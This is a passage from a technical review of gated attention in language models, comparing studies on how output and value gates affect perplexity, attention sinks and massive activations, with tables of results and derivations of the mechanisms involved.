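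The point about amplification is weaker because the limit on the gate is relative to a scale that the model can learn. If training doubles the output projection, a sigmoid gate covers the range from 0 to 2. Neither function can reproduce a negative ratio between two outputs. The point about the starting value is sounder, and it recalls the doubled gate that Bondarenko and colleagues used for pretrained models.

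### What a gate costs

Qiu and colleagues measured an increase of less than 2% in running time but do not specify which gate variant they timed. Every token uses all the gate parameters, which are equal to about 8% of the model's active parameters for the element-wise output gate and less than 0.1% for the head-wise gate. An increase below 2% is therefore easy to believe for the head-wise gate, while the increase for the element-wise gate probably depends more on the hardware and the rest of the model.

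Developers have used element-wise gates despite their higher parameter count. Trinity Large, a language model described in Raschka's *gated attention*, has one in each of its 60 attention layers. In 45 layers, tokens attend only within a window of 4,096 tokens, and in the other 15 they attend to the whole text.

### The non-linearity argument

Qiu and colleagues explain the ranking of the positions by two steps that every attended token goes through. A head multiplies the token's hidden state x_j by the value matrix W_V and later multiplies the weighted sum by W_O. Both steps are linear, so the two matrices merge into one:

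o_i = (Σ_j a_ij x_j W_V) W_O = Σ_j a_ij x_j (W_V W_O)

The parameter counts imply that hidden states in this model have 2,048 entries. The merged matrix is therefore 2,048 by 2,048, but its rank is at most 128, the size of a head, so the head can pass on at most 128 independent features of a token. Eight query heads share each value matrix, which constrains their merged matrices further.

A non-linear function between W_V and W_O would prevent the two matrices from merging, and neural networks can generally represent more functions when a non-linearity separates their linear layers. Gates on the values and on the attention output both sit between these matrices. A gate after the output projection has no effect, which Qiu and colleagues attribute to its position after both matrices.

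The argument is partly right for the element-wise output gate. The gate turns the merged matrix into W_V diag(g_i) W_O, where g_i holds the gate values for token i, so the matrix can emphasize different features for each token. But its rank is still at most 128, and the head's outputs still all lie in the same subspace of at most 128 dimensions.

*Gated Sparse Attention* (2026) presents the argument as a theorem about a layer with gates on both the values and the attention output. Its proof relies on the universal approximation theorem, by which sufficiently wide networks with sigmoid units can approximate any continuous function on a bounded region. But an attention head has a fixed width, and W_O still limits what it can output, so the proof doesn't show that a gated head overcomes the rank limit.

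The head-wise gate is a more serious problem for the argument. Its factor g_i is a single number, which can move freely through the formula:

o_i = g_i Σ_j a_ij x_j (W_V W_O) = Σ_j (g_i a_ij) x_j (W_V W_O)

With a head-wise output gate, W_V and W_O still merge into one matrix, and the only change is that the head's effective attention weights add up to g_i instead of one. The two matrices also merge with a head-wise value gate, which replaces a_ij with g_j a_ij. These two gates achieved 88% and 82% of the element-wise output gate's reduction in perplexity. A non-linearity between W_V and W_O can therefore explain at most a small part of the benefit, unless element-wise gates work for a different reason than head-wise ones.

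### Testing the explanation

Qiu and colleagues ran several controls to isolate the effect of non-linearity. In the table, the share of the gain is each control's reduction in perplexity as a fraction of the reduction from the element-wise output gate. The last column shows what each change does to the merged matrix W_V W_O.

| Change to the attention output | Perplexity | Share of the gain | Effect on the merged matrix |
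|---|---|---|---|
| SiLU applied directly | 5.975 | 19% | Prevents the merger |
| Sigmoid of learned constants, the same for all tokens | 5.917 | 41% | Another fixed matrix |
| Element-wise gate limited to values between 0.5 and 1 | 5.900 | 48% | Varies with the token |
| Linear function of the current token added | 5.882 | 54% | None |
| RMSNorm applied to each head | 5.847 | 68% | Rescaled for each token |
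| Head-wise gate | 5.792 | 88% | Rescaled for each token |
| Element-wise gate | 5.761 | 100% | Varies with the token |

The purest test of non-linearity passes the attention output through SiLU without adding parameters. This keeps the value and output projections from merging into a single linear map, but it achieves only 19% of the gain from gating. Qiu and colleagues note that most benchmark scores did not change.

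In another control, they removed SiLU from the additive variant, so that the layer simply adds XW to the attention output. Perplexity rose from 5.821 to 5.882, which they take as further evidence that non-linearity helps. But the linear version still achieves more than half of the full gain, and its perplexity is well below that of the model with 16 additional query heads, which has the same number of parameters. Giving a head direct access to the current token, outside the softmax, seems to help even without the non-linearity.

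RMSNorm helps considerably and adds almost no parameters. Qiu and colleagues count it as a non-linearity because it divides the head's output by its own size. For any one token, though, this multiplies the whole output by a single number, as a head-wise gate does, and W_O can absorb RMSNorm's learned weights. With either change, the size of a head's output no longer depends only on the weighted average of the value vectors.

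When a head has little to contribute, the gate can shrink its output to almost nothing, whereas RMSNorm enlarges a small output to the standard size. Yet RMSNorm also improved predictions, so part of the improvement must come from something other than a head's ability to do nothing, even if that ability explains much of the effect on outliers.

The control with learned constants is the hardest to reconcile with the explanation. It multiplies each dimension of each head's output by a number between 0 and 1 that is the same for every token. Qiu and colleagues suggest that it works by adding non-linearity, but the numbers are fixed once training ends, and multiplying by a fixed number is a linear operation that W_O could perform on its own. The model can represent exactly the same functions as one without the constants, yet its perplexity is 0.109 lower.

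The difference could come from how the constants affect training. They start at 0.5, which halves the initial attention outputs, and they change how quickly the model adjusts the scale of each dimension. Some of the difference could also be random variation between training runs, which repeated runs would measure. If chance accounts for even a third of the difference, the element-wise gate's 0.031 lead over the head-wise gate is not meaningful either.

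The gate limited to values between 0.5 and 1 is still non-linear but cannot approach zero, and it achieves less than half of the gain. Qiu and colleagues conclude that a good gate must also be sparse, meaning that most of its values are close to zero. This explanation fits the results better than non-linearity alone, although RMSNorm achieved a larger gain without sparsity.

### Later theories of expressiveness

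Two theoretical studies from 2026 try to explain the benefit of gates. In *A Statistical Theory of Gated Attention*, Nguyen, Pham and colleagues (2026) treat an attention layer as a hierarchical mixture of experts, in which each expert is a simple function of the input and the attention weights determine how much it counts. For ordinary attention, the number of samples needed to recover the experts to within an error of ε grows like exp(ε^(−1/τ)), where τ is a positive constant. With a non-linear function after the values or after the attention output, it grows only like ε^(−4). A non-linear function on the queries or keys brings no such improvement, because the experts remain linear. The theory ranks these four positions in the same order as the experiments.

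The rate is slow because the data cannot separate two parameters of an ordinary expert. The expert contributes a product such as ω · (a · x), where ω comes from the output projection and a from the value matrix, and doubling a while halving ω leaves the product unchanged. If the expert is instead a suitable non-linear function of a · x, the two changes no longer cancel. In simulations with two-dimensional inputs and two heads, the error in the recovered parameters fell roughly as n^(−0.5) with a sigmoid and as n^(−0.12) without one, where n is the number of samples.

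These results have limited bearing on language models, for two reasons. First, they concern how well the parameters are recovered, not how well the model predicts. Nguyen and colleagues prove that even ordinary attention learns the overall function at a nearly optimal rate, and perplexity depends only on that function. Second, their "gate" is a function applied directly to the values or the attention output, like the SiLU control that achieved 19% of the gain. Qiu and colleagues instead recommend multiplying the output by a separate factor. With that gate, doubling W_V and halving W_O still leaves the layer's output unchanged, so the ambiguity remains and the faster rate doesn't follow from the proof.

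An ordinary attention head can only average its value vectors, so the outputs it can produce from three of them fill a flat triangle. *Gating Enables Curvature* (Bathula and Joshi, 2026) proves that the set of possible outputs is flat for any number of value vectors, and that a multiplicative gate can bend it into a curved surface. In one example, a gate turns part of a plane into part of a sphere. In the paper's experiments, gated models did better than ungated ones on tasks where a curved boundary separates the classes, but had no consistent advantage when the boundary was straight.

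Unlike the argument about merged matrices, this account also covers head-wise gates. If a gate multiplies each point of a plane by a number inversely proportional to the point's distance from zero, all the points end up at the same distance from zero, on a sphere. RMSNorm does this before it applies its learned weights. Curvature could therefore explain why gating and RMSNorm help, but not why adding a linear function or multiplying by constants helps. The theorem describes what a single attention layer can represent, but a Transformer's non-linear feed-forward blocks can also bend its representations, so it is unclear how much a large language model gains from curvature within the attention layer.

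## Which gates remove attention sinks, and which remove massive activations?

Two gates can give nearly the same perplexity but leave very different outliers. In the 15-billion-parameter model of Qiu and colleagues, sharing one output gate across all heads gave nearly the same perplexity as a head-wise gate, but the first token drew four times as much attention as it did with the head-wise gate. Gates also affect sinks and massive activations to different degrees, so the two can be studied separately. This is difficult in ordinary models because the two usually occur in the same tokens. In *Systematic Outliers in Large Language Models*, An, Zhao and colleagues (2025) found that about 95% of extreme activations belong to tokens that also receive extreme attention, where "extreme" means more than 1,000 times the average.

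### Six gates in one model

Qiu and colleagues measured outliers in seven versions of their model. In the table, the mean gate score is the average of all gate values on test text, so a low score means the gate is mostly closed. The maximum activation is an average over layers.

| Gate | Mean gate score | Attention on first token | Maximum activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 46.7% | 1,053 |
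| Output, element-wise | 0.116 | 4.8% | 94 |
| Output, head-wise | 0.172 | 7.3% | 98 |
| Values, element-wise | 0.221 | 29.7% | 125 |
| Output, element-wise, shared by all heads | 0.271 | 30.1% | 286 |
| Output, learned constants | 0.335 | 36.4% | 471 |
| Output, element-wise, limited to 0.5–1 | 0.653 | 45.1% | 892 |

The six gates rank in the same order in all three columns. The more a gate closes on average, the less attention goes to the first token and the smaller the activations are. But attention on the first token increases proportionally much more than the other two measures between the head-wise output gate and the value gate. It rises from 7.3% to 29.7%, while the mean score rises only from 0.172 to 0.221 and the maximum activation from 98 to 125. The average score alone therefore does not explain the change in first-token attention.

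The two gates that nearly remove the sink depend on the current token, have separate values for each head and can go almost to zero. Each of the other four lacks at least one of these properties. The value gate depends on the attended token, the shared gate applies the same values to all heads, the learned constants are the same for every token, and the last gate cannot go below 0.5. With any of these four, the first token receives at least 64% of the attention it receives without a gate.

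In Qiu and colleagues' measurements, the value gate and the shared gate each reduce attention to the first token by more than a third, although the researchers write that neither gate reduces it. The maximum activation is also far lower with the shared gate (286) than without gating (1,053), although they describe the two models' activations as comparable. Their main conclusion, that a sink does not require massive activations, still holds, because the value gate reduces the maximum activation by 88% and leaves a large sink.

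Layer-by-layer measurements show that in the ungated model, the feed-forward block of the sixth layer adds massive activations to the residual stream, and strong sinks appear from that layer on. In the output-gated model, activations grow gradually with depth, and no layer has a pronounced sink. Activations grow similarly in the value-gated model, but some sinks remain.

### A second test with 7 billion parameters

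Sun and colleagues (2026) independently tested gates on a dense Llama-style model with 7 billion parameters and 32 heads per layer. Every token uses all the parameters in a dense model, unlike in the mixture-of-experts model above. They trained the model on one public web dataset and evaluated it on text from another. They state a training length of 100 billion tokens, but their listed settings, 5,000 steps of 2 million tokens each, amount to only 10 billion.

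The gates differ in both input and granularity. Per-channel and per-head gates correspond to element-wise and head-wise gates, and a per-token gate has a single value for the whole attention layer. The sink ratio is a proportion of heads. Unlike the maximum in the previous table, the peak activation is not averaged over layers.

| Input of the gate | Granularity | Perplexity | Sink ratio | Peak activation |
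|---|---|---|---|---|
| No gate | – | 10.1 | 46.0% | 3,818 |
| Current hidden state | Per channel | 10.0 | 4.5% | 202 |
| Current hidden state | Per head | 10.1 | 6.4% | 186 |
| Current hidden state | Per token | 10.2 | 31.2% | 316 |
| None (learned constants) | Per channel | 10.1 | 42.2% | 1,922 |
| None (learned constants) | Per head | 10.1 | 41.3% | 1,884 |
| None (learned constants) | One for the layer | 10.2 | 44.3% | 1,797 |
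| Position in the text | Not specified | 10.1 | 41.1% | 1,755 |
| Token embedding | Not specified | 10.0 | 31.1% | 1,966 |

As in the first experiment, the two designs that work are the per-channel and per-head gates that take the hidden state as input. They cut the sink ratio by about 90% and the peak activation by about 95%, and perplexity barely changes.

The gated models' unchanged perplexity matters because a low sink ratio can also be a sign of poor training. When Sun and colleagues cut the learning rate to a quarter its normal value, the sink ratio fell to 18.6%, but perplexity rose to 11.8. Shrinking the heads from 128 dimensions to 8 lowered the ratio to 4.1%, about the same as with the best gate, but raised perplexity to 11.3.

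The sink ratio varies between 18.6% and 51.5% across the five learning rates in the study, and each setting has only one reported result, so the drop from 46.0% to about 42% with learned constants may mean little. The drop to 4.5% at unchanged perplexity is much harder to attribute to chance, especially since another team found nearly the same effect in a different model. Qiu and colleagues also report that gated models remain free of sinks after 3.5 trillion training tokens, so longer training does not seem to bring them back.

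### The gate must depend on context

In the 7-billion-parameter experiment, a gate had to read the current token's hidden state, which combines the token's identity with its context, to remove the attention sinks. A gate that read only the token embedding, the vector that represents a token before the first layer, reduced the sink ratio by about a third. The embedding identifies the token but contains no information about the preceding text. A gate that depended only on the token's position had no more effect than learned constants.

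This fits the idea that heads need a way to do nothing. Suppose a head looks for an earlier mention of the current name, which exists only from the second time the name appears. The token embedding is the same each time, so a gate computed only from the embedding has the same value each time. A sink does not have this limitation, because the head's query is computed from the hidden state and can direct attention to the sequence's first token when there is no earlier mention and to the earlier mention when there is one. An explicit gate has to be at least as flexible to replace the sink.

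### Why gates on the values keep the sink

At first sight, the abstention study by Wang contradicts all this. He trained models with a gate in every head, and their first-token sinks did not disappear. But his gates act on the values, not on the attention output. The factor g_j for an attended token comes from the same value vector v_j that it multiplies. Wang used two versions. The norm gate depends only on the length of the vector,

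g_j = sigmoid(8 (‖v_j‖ / √d − τ))

where d is the size of the head and τ a learned threshold. The projection gate depends on its direction as well:

g_j = sigmoid(w · v_j + b)

The result therefore agrees with the 29.7% that Qiu and colleagues found for their value gate. Wang distinguishes the two kinds of gate and did not train a model with an output gate.

A short proof in his paper explains why a value gate needs a sink. The gated output equals

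y_i = Z_i Σ_j ã_ij v_j, with Z_i = Σ_j a_ij g_j

where the new weights ã_ij = a_ij g_j / Z_i again add up to one. Z_i is the factor by which the gate scales the head's output for token i. Since the g_j are the same for all later tokens, a head can lower Z_i for one token and not for another only by changing its attention weights. To contribute almost nothing, it must attend to tokens with nearly closed gates.

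For example, suppose that the first token has a gate value of 0.02 and all other tokens have 0.9. If a head wants to scale its output by 0.1 and gives the first token a weight of a, then

0.02a + 0.9(1 − a) = 0.1, which gives a ≈ 0.91

The head has to put 91% of its attention on the first token, which is an attention sink. An output gate would take the value 0.1 and leave the attention weights unchanged. Closing the value gates on the other tokens as well would not help, because it would also block the head's output to tokens that need the information.

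Wang's measurements in models with 124 million parameters show this substitution directly. The table includes his models with an imaginary token for abstention. The last column gives the length of the first token's value vector, before any gate, divided by the average length at later positions.

| Model | Attention on first token | Attention on imaginary token | Relative length of first value vector |
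|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 6.0% | – | 0.42 |
| Norm gate | 3.7% | – | 0.65 |
| Projection gate | 7.1% | – | 1.16 |
| Imaginary token | 0.5% | 31.1% | 0.99 |
| Imaginary token and norm gate | 0.4% | 18.6% | 0.96 |
| Imaginary token and projection gate | 0.8% | 20.1% | 0.99 |

In the ordinary model, the first token has a short value vector, so attending to it adds little to the head's output. With the projection gate, that vector is slightly longer than average, and the gate suppresses its contribution instead. The head still puts unneeded attention on the first token. The imaginary token, by contrast, acts like an output gate set by the current token's attention scores, and it fully replaces the sink.

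The value gate in Qiu and colleagues' experiments differs from the output gate in two ways: it depends on the attended token, and groups of heads have to share it along with the values. In Wang's models, every head has its own values and gate, and the sink remains, so sharing cannot be the only reason that value gates fail to remove it.

The sink measurements come from only one training run per variant, and the ordinary model's sink is weak at this size, so the difference between 6.0% and 7.1% is not meaningful. The gates also started almost fully open, at about 0.98, a choice that left strong outliers in the 2023 experiments of Bondarenko and colleagues. But Wang's gates had partly closed by the end of training, to an attention-weighted average of 0.46 for the norm gate and 0.47 for the projection gate. The study did not measure massive activations, so whether these gates reduce them is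 unknown from this evidence.

The imaginary token has a similar effect in OpenAI's much larger gpt-oss-20b, which has 20 billion parameters and one such token in every head. Wang found that in the 12 layers with a limited attention window, the imaginary token receives 48% of the attention and the first token only 0.3%. In the 12 layers that attend to the whole text, the imaginary token receives 34%. Six of these layers still put 9% to 17% of the remaining attention on the first token, but that token's value vector is at least as long as those of other tokens. Wang therefore interprets this as attention to the token's content, not as a sink.

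### Value-State Gated Attention

Bu, Zhong and colleagues (2025) introduced the projection gate in *Value-State Gated Attention for Mitigating Extreme-Token Phenomena in Transformers*. They report that it greatly reduces attention sinks and keeps the value vectors at a normal length. Wang's results support the claim about value vectors but not the one about attention sinks.

Their argument starts from a cycle that Guo and colleagues described in 2024. If L is the training loss, the gradient for the value vector of token j in an ordinary head is

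∂L/∂v_j = Σ_i a_ij ∂L/∂y_i

The more attention a token receives, the more gradient reaches its value vector. When a head has nothing to contribute, training therefore shrinks the sink's value vector. The sink then becomes an even better target for unneeded attention, which strengthens the gradient further.

With the gate of Bu and colleagues, the gradient becomes

∂L/∂v_j = Σ_i a_ij (g_j I + g_j (1 − g_j) w v_jᵀ) ∂L/∂y_i

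where I is the identity matrix. The first term reflects the value vector's role as content and the second its influence on its own gate. Both approach zero as the gate closes. The sink's value vector then no longer shrinks, however much attention it receives.

This explains the normal length of the value vectors, but not why the sink should disappear. Once the gate on the first token has closed, attending to that token is a convenient way to do nothing, and nothing in the calculation would move the attention elsewhere. Wang's projection-gate model seems to have ended up in this state.

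Bu and colleagues also claim that their gate breaks the cycle more effectively than earlier gates, which are computed from the hidden state. But the gradient they derive for a hidden-state gate, Σ_i g_j a_ij ∂L/∂y_i, also approaches zero as the gate closes. A hidden-state gate can also reproduce any gate computed from the value vector, because v_j = x_j W_V and the gate's input v_j · w is therefore a linear function of the hidden state x_j. Any advantage would have to come from the second term in the gradient for their gate, which matters only while the gate is partly open.

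The comparison by Bu and colleagues does not cover output gates. They describe the gates of Bondarenko and colleagues and of Qiu and colleagues with a formula that places a factor g_j for each attended token inside the sum, but the gates those studies recommend multiply the finished sum by a factor g_i that belongs to the current token. Their theoretical argument for gating by value is therefore an argument against another kind of value gate.

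### Each head needs its own gate

A per-token gate is computed from the hidden state and can close, but like a gate after the output projection, it can only scale the attention layer's output as a whole. If one head has a useful output for a token and the other 31 do not, the gate has to stay open for that head, so the other 31 still need a sink.

The results fit this explanation. The per-token gate of Sun and colleagues left 68% of the original sink ratio. The shared gate of Qiu and colleagues, which can at least treat the dimensions within a head differently, left 64% of the original attention on the first token. The two measures differ, but in both experiments a shared gate removed only about a third of the sink. Separate values for each dimension matter much less than separate values for each head, since head-wise gates came close to element-wise gates on both measures in both studies.

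Qiu and colleagues found that the shared gate's values were higher than those of the separate gates in most layers. One would expect this if different heads need their gates closed at different tokens, since a shared gate that closed as often as the separate gates would block too much.

### The gate must be able to shrink the output

A gate limited to values between 0.5 and 1 left the sink almost unchanged, at 45.1%, even though it depends on the context and has separate values for each head. Its largest value is only twice its smallest, and the output projection can rescale the whole output but can't widen this ratio.

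Other measurements by Qiu and colleagues indicate that shrinking the attention output by a factor of two is far too little. In the model with the element-wise output gate, the gate reduced the output's average magnitude from 0.71 to 0.05, a factor of 14. The ungated model's attention output was about as small as the gated output, apparently because of its sinks, so a gate that replaces them has to be able to shrink the output by a comparable amount. Neither of the two large comparisons tested lower limits between 0 and 0.5 on the gate's values, so it is not known how close to zero a gate must be able to get.

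An and colleagues trained five versions of GPT-2, a small language model, to test whether attention heads need to shrink their output or only to add something to it. In the table, y is the ordinary attention output, v′ is a learned vector, and S(x) is a learned factor that depends on the input. p is the softmax weight that an extra token with a learned key would receive. The formula for the fourth version follows from splitting the softmax into the extra token and all the others.

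| Version | Output of the head | Outliers |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary attention | y | Present |
| Fixed bias | y + v′ | Present |
| Context-dependent bias | y + p v′ | Present |
| Extra token in the softmax | (1 − p) y + p v′ | Prevented |
| Context-dependent scaling | S(x) y | Prevented |

The third and fourth versions differ only in the factor 1 − p, which scales down the contribution of the real tokens. Scaling the output was enough, but adding a vector that depends on the context was not. An and colleagues conclude that outliers act as hidden scaling factors in the attention layer. The fifth version is in effect an output gate, so the experiment also confirms the results above at a small scale.

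Wang found something similar when he applied the norm gate to the attention weights and then renormalized them to sum to one. Because this gate could move attention between tokens but not reduce the total, it could not shrink the output, and the models hardly used it. After training, its average value was between 0.987 and 0.999, and validation loss improved by at most 0.0017.

### More kinds of gate reduce massive activations

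More kinds of gate work against massive activations than against sinks. A value gate reduced the maximum activation from 1,053 to 125, and a per-token gate reduced the maximum from 3,818 to 316, though both left most of the sink in place. So neither dependence on the current token nor separate gate values for each head seems necessary for a large reduction.

In the 7-billion-parameter model, the per-token gate and the gate on the token embedding have nearly the same sink ratio (31.2% and 31.1%), but the peak activation is six times as high with the embedding gate. A gate's effect on attention sinks is therefore not enough to predict its effect on activations.

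Even gates that take no input, only learned constants, reduced activations by about half in both studies, although they do not extend what the model can represent. In the experiment by Sun and colleagues, the five gates that do not read the hidden state all have peak activations between 1,755 and 1,966, whatever their granularity and whether they use constants, positions or token embeddings. Chance is unlikely to explain such close agreement. As with perplexity, the constants may work through their effect on training, since peaks also depend strongly on the optimizer's settings. Halving the learning rate lowered the peak from 3,818 to 2,251.

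Only part of the reduction in massive activations can therefore count as evidence that the gate has taken over the sink's function. In the 7-billion-parameter model, including a factor roughly halves the peak, and letting that factor depend on the hidden state reduces the peak another six- to tenfold.

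## Why would a model that has a gate stop building sinks and outliers?

In an ordinary model, attention sinks and massive activations are part of a chain of steps that runs from an early feed-forward block to the attention scores. Sun and colleagues traced this chain in trained Llama and Qwen models. They argue that the sink works as a gate on each head, so a model with an explicit gate does not need to build one from a sink. They also trained models in which one of the steps cannot occur, to find out which steps are necessary.

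### How a feed-forward block produces massive activations

In LLaMA2-7B, the feed-forward block of the second layer adds massive activations to the residual stream in a single step, and the feed-forward block of the second-to-last layer cancels them. The blocks in between typically change the affected dimensions by amounts 100 to 1,000 times smaller.

The two blocks are of the SwiGLU type, which is common in current language models. For a normalized hidden state h, written as a column, such a block computes

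F(h) = W_down (SiLU(W_gate h) ⊙ (W_up h))

where the three matrices are learned. Sun and colleagues found that at tokens with massive activations, SiLU passes its input on almost unchanged, as it does for any large positive number. The block therefore multiplies two linear functions of h, and each entry k of its output is approximately a quadratic function:

F(h)_k ≈ hᵀ S_k h

The matrix S_k combines the weights that contribute to entry k, and its eigenvalues measure how strongly it acts along different directions. In the few dimensions with massive activations, one eigenvalue λ_k is far larger than the rest, which leaves

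F(h)_k ≈ λ_k (s · h)² = λ_k d cos² θ

Here s is the direction that belongs to this eigenvalue, with length 1, d is the number of dimensions and θ is the angle between s and h. The second step holds because RMSNorm gives every hidden state a length of √d, if one counts its learned weights as part of the next matrix. (The paper prints √d cos θ at this point, apparently by mistake.)

A random direction in 4,096 dimensions typically has a cosine of about 1/64 with s, so d cos² θ is about 1. A hidden state at 60 degrees to s has a cosine of 0.5, which makes d cos² θ 1,024. So moderate alignment with s is enough to make the output about a thousand times larger than usual. The affected dimensions all have nearly the same direction s, so they become extreme together, in fixed proportions that depend on the eigenvalues λ_k.

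Squaring makes this step efficient, but massive activations also arise without it. Sun and colleagues replaced the feed-forward blocks of their 7-billion-parameter model with three alternatives: the older two-layer GELU design, a single linear layer, and additional attention layers.

| Feed-forward block | Perplexity | Sink ratio | Peak activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| SwiGLU | 10.1 | 46.0% | 3,818 |
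| GELU | 10.1 | 69.3% | 3,369 |
| Single linear layer | 12.5 | 58.9% | 688 |
| Attention layers instead | 10.8 | 73.9% | 637 |

With the last two designs, the extreme values build up over several layers and stay smaller. SwiGLU therefore explains how Llama models reach such values in one step, but not why they arise. All three alternatives have lower peaks than SwiGLU but a higher sink ratio.

### Why the first token

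The amplification requires a hidden state that lines up with s. The first token can attend only to itself, so its attention weight is 1 in every head, whatever the text. If x₁ is its normalized hidden state, the attention block adds

Σ_h x₁ W_V^(h) W_O^(h)

where the sum runs over the heads. This is the same linear function for every text, and training can adjust it so that it turns almost any first token towards s. At later positions, the result also depends on the preceding tokens.

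Sun and colleagues tested this by placing every token of the vocabulary in the first position. In LLaMA2-7B, 99.65% of the 32,000 tokens produced massive activations there, as did at least 98.4% of tokens in each of six other models. Most of the exceptions were rare characters whose embeddings had hardly changed during training. The tokens that produced massive activations in the first position rarely did so at later positions.

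Full stops and line breaks can behave like a first token. In early layers, many heads at these tokens attend mostly to the token itself, so the attention block again acts almost like a fixed linear function. Sun and colleagues trace this to the tokens' embeddings, which point in nearly the same direction as RMSNorm's learned weights and are therefore unusually large after normalization.

### From a massive activation to a fixed key

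As described earlier, RMSNorm makes hidden states with massive activations nearly identical. Suppose one of a hidden state's 4,096 entries is 2,622 and the others are around 0.2. The root mean square is about 41, so the large entry becomes 64 and the others shrink to about 0.005. No entry can exceed 64, the square root of 4,096, before RMSNorm applies its learned weights. Doubling the massive activation would therefore barely change the normalized vector, which fits the earlier finding that training without weight decay led to a much higher peak but not to more sinks.

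The key of such a token depends on only a few rows of the key matrix:

k₁ = x₁ W_K ≈ Σ_{i∈C} c_i (row i of W_K)

C is the set of dimensions with massive activations, and c_i are their normalized values. These values are nearly the same for every text, so the first token's key is too. In heads with a sink, the queries of other tokens lie closer to this key than to ordinary keys, so the first token gets a high score almost regardless of content. In heads without a sink, the queries are about equally far from this key and from ordinary keys.

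The same calculation applies to the value matrix. To give the sink a small value vector, training only has to make a combination of a few of the matrix's rows small. This may be how sink tokens get their small value vectors.

A sink also needs a head with enough dimensions to keep its key apart from the others. This would explain why the 7-billion-parameter model had few sinks when its heads were very small. Larger heads also give the model more capacity, so Sun and colleagues also compared head sizes while keeping the total number of dimensions constant. The sink ratio was 11.0% with 512 heads of 8 dimensions and 52.1% with 16 heads of 256.

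### Do sinks follow from massive activations?

*A Single Layer to Explain Them All* also traces massive activations to one early layer, which it calls the massive emergence layer, and largely agrees with Sun and colleagues on its location. Both studies place it at layer 7 in Qwen3-8B. In Qwen2.5-7B, *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* places it at layer 4, while Sun and colleagues found contributions from the feed-forward blocks of layers 4 and 5.

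*A Single Layer to Explain Them All* puts more emphasis on normalization. In Qwen3-4B, the RMSNorm before the feed-forward block of layer 7 enlarges the first token far more than the others, because much of that token lies in dimensions where its learned weights are large. Removing this RMSNorm made the massive activation much smaller but did not eliminate it. Without the feed-forward block, large values still appeared but faded in deeper layers. The two accounts are compatible, since Sun and colleagues treat the RMSNorm's learned weights as part of the matrices that follow, so these weights help determine λ_k and s.

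The studies disagree about the sinks. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* concludes that massive activations, not softmax, cause sinks. In its examples, sinks appear in the layers after the massive emergence layer, and masking selected dimensions of the first token's hidden state weakens them. But the massive emergence layer itself already has a sink, which the massive activation cannot have caused, because attention comes before the feed-forward block where that activation arises. The paper attributes this sink to the first token's hidden state, which already points in a nearly fixed direction by then. This implies that a sink can form before the extreme values do.

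*Transient Reserves, Sink Dampers, and the Failure of Eigenvalue Reasoning* (2026) compares the layers in which massive activations and sinks increase most. Massive activations increased most two layers before sinks did in GPT-2, one layer before in Pythia, and in the same layer in Llama. This order would be expected if trained models use massive activations to form sinks, but it does not rule out that a differently built model could form sinks in another way.

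*A Single Layer to Explain Them All* also warns against removing sinks completely. Masking every dimension of the first token before attention reduced the MMLU score of a fine-tuned Qwen3-4B from 53.77 to 27.72, but when the mask was also applied during fine-tuning, the score was 52.40. A fully masked token has a key and a value of zero, so it adds exp(0) = 1 to the softmax denominator and nothing to the output, like the extra 1 that Xiao and colleagues tried. A trained model thus depends heavily on its sink, but it can recover most of its performance on this test if fine-tuned with a substitute.

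### The sink as an implicit gate

Bondarenko and colleagues proposed that heads use sinks to do nothing, and a sink with a value of zero does act as a sigmoid gate, as shown earlier. Fu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Sink Forges Native MoE in Attention Layers*, apply this to the first token in ordinary models. At token i, the sink multiplies the head's output by

1 − a_i1 = sigmoid(L_i − s_i1)

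where a_i1 is the attention weight on the first token, s_i1 is its score, and L_i is the logarithm of the summed exponentials of all other scores. Like a head-wise output gate, this factor differs between heads and depends on the current token. The assumption of a zero value is nearly correct in trained models. When Fu and colleagues set the first token's value vector to exactly zero, performance hardly changed.

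This is where the constant key matters. The first token's score is

s_i1 = x_i W_Q k₁ᵀ / √d_k

If k₁ is the same for every text, then W_Q k₁ᵀ / √d_k is a fixed vector u. Apart from the position encoding, which rotates queries and keys, the two gates are therefore

- sink: sigmoid(L_i − x_i · u)
- head-wise output gate: sigmoid(x_i · w)

The attention sink and the output gate both contain a learned linear function of the current hidden state, with weights u for the sink and w for the gate. An ordinary Llama-style model produces u through a feed-forward block, a massive activation, RMSNorm and the key matrix, whereas a gated model learns w directly as a parameter.

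A gate with constant values, or a single gate for the whole layer, cannot reproduce the factor 1 − a_i1. This explains why the gates that nearly removed the sinks in the 7-billion-parameter model were computed from the current hidden state and had separate values for each head or dimension.

The two gates are not fully equivalent. L_i rises when a token other than the sink matches the query well, so a sink automatically suppresses the head less when there is something relevant to attend to. An explicit gate is computed without the attention scores and depends on what earlier layers have written into the hidden state. This could be one reason why gated models still put a little attention on the first token.

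An explicit gate makes a sink redundant, but a model could still use both, since the two factors multiply. A plausible reason it doesn't is that the gate is easier to learn. A small change to w closes the gate, whereas a sink requires coordinated changes to several matrices. Once the gates have closed where needed, a sink can reduce the loss only slightly further. None of the ablations tests this explanation directly. One test would be to freeze the gates at 0.5 from the start of training until sinks form, then unfreeze them. If the sinks persisted, the order in which gates and sinks develop would matter.

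Sinks may also make attention less precise, a problem that explicit gates avoid. Fu and colleagues plotted queries and keys from several models on texts of 2,000 tokens. In ordinary models, the queries cluster near the first token's key, and the other keys lie far from it. In models with a gate or an extra softmax term, the queries and keys are more spread out. Fu and colleagues argue that the clustering makes it harder for a head to distinguish between the other tokens, especially in long texts. The plots reduce each vector to two dimensions, so they illustrate the clustering but do not measure how much precision is lost.

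Some sinks may serve another purpose. Wang cites Fesser and colleagues (2026), who distinguish sinks that let a head do nothing from sinks that broadcast information to other tokens. In their view, gating addresses only the first kind.

### Filtering out irrelevant context

Qiu and colleagues instead propose that sparse gate values filter out context irrelevant to the current token, and that this reduces the sink. To check whether the gate is selective, they multiplied the ungated attention output by the average gate value. This produced fewer entries near zero than the actual gate did, so the gate does not shrink all entries by the same factor.

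With a head-wise gate, filtering is hard to distinguish from doing nothing. The gate scales the head's whole output, so it cannot discard an irrelevant token and keep a relevant one. Wang likewise writes that such a gate lets a head abstain but cannot filter individual values. An element-wise gate also acts only after the head has added the tokens together.

The existing comparisons favour the implicit gate as an explanation for the sinks. Head-wise gates removed nearly as much of the sink as element-wise gates, so selective filtering within a head is not necessary to remove the sink. The value gate can suppress individual tokens and was mostly closed, yet most of the sink remained. Sparse filtering is therefore not sufficient either, unless the gate depends on the current token.

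A more direct test would first give every head another way to do nothing, such as the imaginary token with a value of zero, and then add an output gate. If the gate only replaces the sink, it should stay mostly open and barely reduce the loss. If it filters context, it should still close often and reduce the loss.

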